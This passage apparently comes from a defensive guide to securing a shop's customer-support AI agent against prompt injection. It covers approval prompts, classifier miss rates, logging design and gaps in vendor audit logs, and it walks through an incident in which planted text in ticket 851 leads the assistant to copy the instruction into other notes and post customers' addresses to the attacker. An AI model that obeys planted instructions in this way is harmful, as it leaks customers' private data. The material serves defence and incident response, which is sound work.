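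The Prudentia system gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email as trusted. If the email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but the user then vouches for every sentence in the email, including any they skimmed. Prudentia has no equivalent endorsement for releasing secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

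Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person will stop every action caused by an attack, but the tester study makes that doubtful. People may be more attentive when they see fewer prompts, but this experiment didn't measure that. In the shop, the integrity rule would also trigger a prompt for every ticket reply, unless the shop applied the rule only to fields such as the refund.

A classifier that reviews actions automatically doesn't tire, but it makes mistakes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic figures for auto mode, which had a 17% miss rate on real traffic and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Willison points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

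Anthropic lets Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files skip the classifier, because they can't change anything. If the shop copied this design, the assistant could read all 10,000 customer records without review, and the classifier would first act when the assistant tried to write. The shop should have the classifier check unusually broad lookups too.

The three methods work best on different decisions. Software can block an address that the ticket's owner is not allowed to read, a classifier can flag a suspicious draft, and an employee can decide whether a refund is fair.

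The shop should also test how well its employees review proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and inserting incorrect proposals that the software will stop before they take effect. If employees approve drafts with the wrong customer's address, the assistant is effectively unsupervised, even if the shop's policy requires approval.

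### What to log

Approvals will fail sometimes, and the shop then has to find out what happened. For each session, the log should record the employee's request, any approvals, and the following:

| Record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | Ticket 851, second version | Which sessions read the planted text |
| Its author | A stranger with no account | Whether an outsider could have influenced the session |
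| Tool calls | Look up customer 5000, then update ticket 851, with the exact text posted | What the assistant did |
| Data returned | Customer 5000's name and address | What could have leaked |
| Addresses requested | None | Whether data left in a web request |

Ordinary software should write the log where the assistant can't change it. Someone may edit a ticket later, so the log should include the ticket's version number, and the shop needs to keep a copy of each version. Requests from employees' browsers won't appear in the assistant's log, so the shop must collect them from its network equipment.

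A detailed log contains private data. Anthropic warns that activity records from Cowork include users' email addresses and folder paths, and that an error message can repeat part of a request. Few people should have access to the log. If anyone uses an AI model to analyse it, any planted text in the log reaches that model.

### Where the customer's logs are blind

A business that buys an agent gets only the records its supplier provides. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot lists the emails and files Copilot accessed and records whether an injection was detected in any of them. Investigators can use it to find the sessions in which Copilot read a known malicious email. The log identifies each prompt and response by number but omits the text. The common fields Microsoft lists also don't include an email's author or the words of a web search. Investigators can read the prompts and responses in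 a separate tool if they have the right permissions and policies.

Anthropic's audit log export covers the last 180 days and omits chat content, which customers have to export separately. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, customers can now retrieve full transcripts from both agents, including tool calls. The feature is in beta and excludes some versions, such as Claude Code on the web. Cowork sends activity records only after an administrator chooses a destination, so a company that waits until an incident to choose one may have no records of it.

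Logs can also be incomplete, so an empty log doesn't prove that nothing happened. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* describes how Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could give users information from a file without recording the access. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 but told Korman it would not inform customers. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own network had no record of it.

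The shop can find many of these gaps in advance if a reviewer plants a harmless marked sentence in a test ticket, has the assistant read it, and then tries to reconstruct the session from the logs.

### One malicious ticket in 40 sessions

Suppose the shop kept its original design, in which the assistant can look up any customer and handle many tickets in one session. Ticket 851 stays open from Monday to Friday, and the assistant reads it whenever someone asks about open tickets. On Friday an employee notices a stranger's home address in it.

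1. **Stop the leak.** The shop hides ticket 851 from the website, suspends the assistant and ends its open sessions. It revokes the assistant's mailbox token, database passwords and model provider key. This stops further access, including by anyone who has stolen a copy, but can't recover data that has already left.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Before changing anything, staff save the ticket's versions, the assistant's log, the website's log and the affected records.
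3. **Find the sessions.** The log shows that 40 sessions read ticket 851. Two of them copied its instruction into staff notes on other tickets, and nine more sessions read those notes, which makes 49. Staff repeat the search until it finds no new sessions. They also look for similar wording in other tickets and emails, since the stranger may have sent several.
4. **Sort them by who could see the output.** Staff look at everything each session did after it read the planted text:

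| What the session did | Sessions | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only on the employee's screen | 34 | Outside images or links, and decisions based on a false summary |
| Updated other customers' tickets | 11 | Data shown to the wrong customer, false replies and changed refund fields |
| Updated ticket 851 | 4 | Data shown to the stranger |

5. **Establish which data were exposed.** In the last four sessions, the database returned 23 customers' records. The assistant posted seven of their addresses to ticket 851, and the website's log shows that the stranger opened the page when five of them were there. The shop treats all seven as exposed, because a notification email may have carried the other two. Staff also check the posted text for invisible characters and encoded strings, which a search for names would miss. In the 11 sessions that updated other tickets, they find one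 more address, shown to the wrong customer. That makes eight people to inform, and the law may set a deadline for telling them and the regulator.
6. **Remove the planted text.** Staff delete it from the ticket, the original email, the two staff notes, saved conversations, the search index and any memory the assistant keeps. They use the change history to restore false values, after checking that nobody has corrected them since. They also mark the backups, because restoring one could bring the text back.

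The shop could arrive at the count of eight only because it had logged the data returned and the text posted. If it had logged only that the assistant used the database, it could not have ruled out any of its 10,000 customers.

Before switching the assistant back on, the shop should remove the path the attack used by having software set the customer number and start a new session for each ticket. Ticket 851 then couldn't reach any customer's record, even if the model followed its instruction. The shop can also replay the ticket on a copy of the system with invented customers, but a refusal there is weak evidence of safety, since the model may refuse the instruction ten times and follow it on the eleventh.
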